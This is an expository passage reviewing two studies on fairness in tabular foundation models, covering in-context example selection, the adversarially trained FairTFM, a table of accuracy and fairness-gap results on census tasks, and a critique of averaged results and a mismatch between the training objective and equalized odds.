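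The choice of in-context examples affects fairness. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) tested three tabular foundation models on eight data sets. They tried removing linear correlations between the features and the group, supplying equal numbers of examples from each group, and supplying only examples of people whose group a separate classifier could not confidently predict. The last method reduced gaps between groups most consistently, including the equal opportunity gap, with little loss of accuracy.

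In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack and colleagues built fairness into the network itself. They trained their model, FairTFM, on 300,000 artificial tables. For each table, they picked a random column to serve as the group and used gradient reversal to train the network against an adversary. They wanted the network to be able to hide whichever column a user later marked as sensitive.

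They tested it on 120 tasks from a 2018 American census survey. Each task combined one of five outcomes, such as income or employment, with one of three group attributes (sex, age or race) and one of eight states. The table shows averages over all the tasks. FairPFN is an earlier tabular model trained to remove the causal effect of the group. The number after FairTFM is the weight on the adversary.

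| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 (no fairness training) | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.098 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.107 | 0.094 |
| FairPFN | 0.690 | 0.043 | 0.069 |
| FairTFM, 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.077 | 0.065 |
| FairTFM, 10 | 0.711 | 0.063 | 0.051 |
| FairTFM, 25 | 0.688 | 0.059 | 0.025 |

FairTFM with the lowest weight matched the accuracy of logistic regression and had smaller gaps on both criteria. At the highest weight, it was about as accurate as FairPFN, with a smaller equal opportunity gap but a larger demographic parity gap. Twelve further tasks from six other data sets showed the same general trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

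This is much broader evidence than LAFTR's ten conditions, but it still concerns averages. The reported standard deviations of FairTFM's equal opportunity gaps, 0.06 to 0.10, are larger than the average gaps, so some gaps were probably much larger than average. On income data from Alabama, ordinary models trained with a fairness constraint for the specific task gave a better balance of accuracy and equal opportunity when the groups were defined by age.

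The training objective also does not match the paper's fairness criterion. Kenfack and colleagues define a fair encoding as one that is independent of the group given the outcome, which is equalized odds. But their adversary sees people with both outcomes and does not receive the outcome, so defeating it aligns the groups' marginal distributions. They tested the encodings by predicting the group from Z on the Alabama data, with a score of 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect separation. The score fell from 0.746 for a similar model without fairness training to 0.542 for FairTFM at the highest weight. This test compared whole groups, so it does not measure how well a classifier could separate the groups among people with Y = 1.
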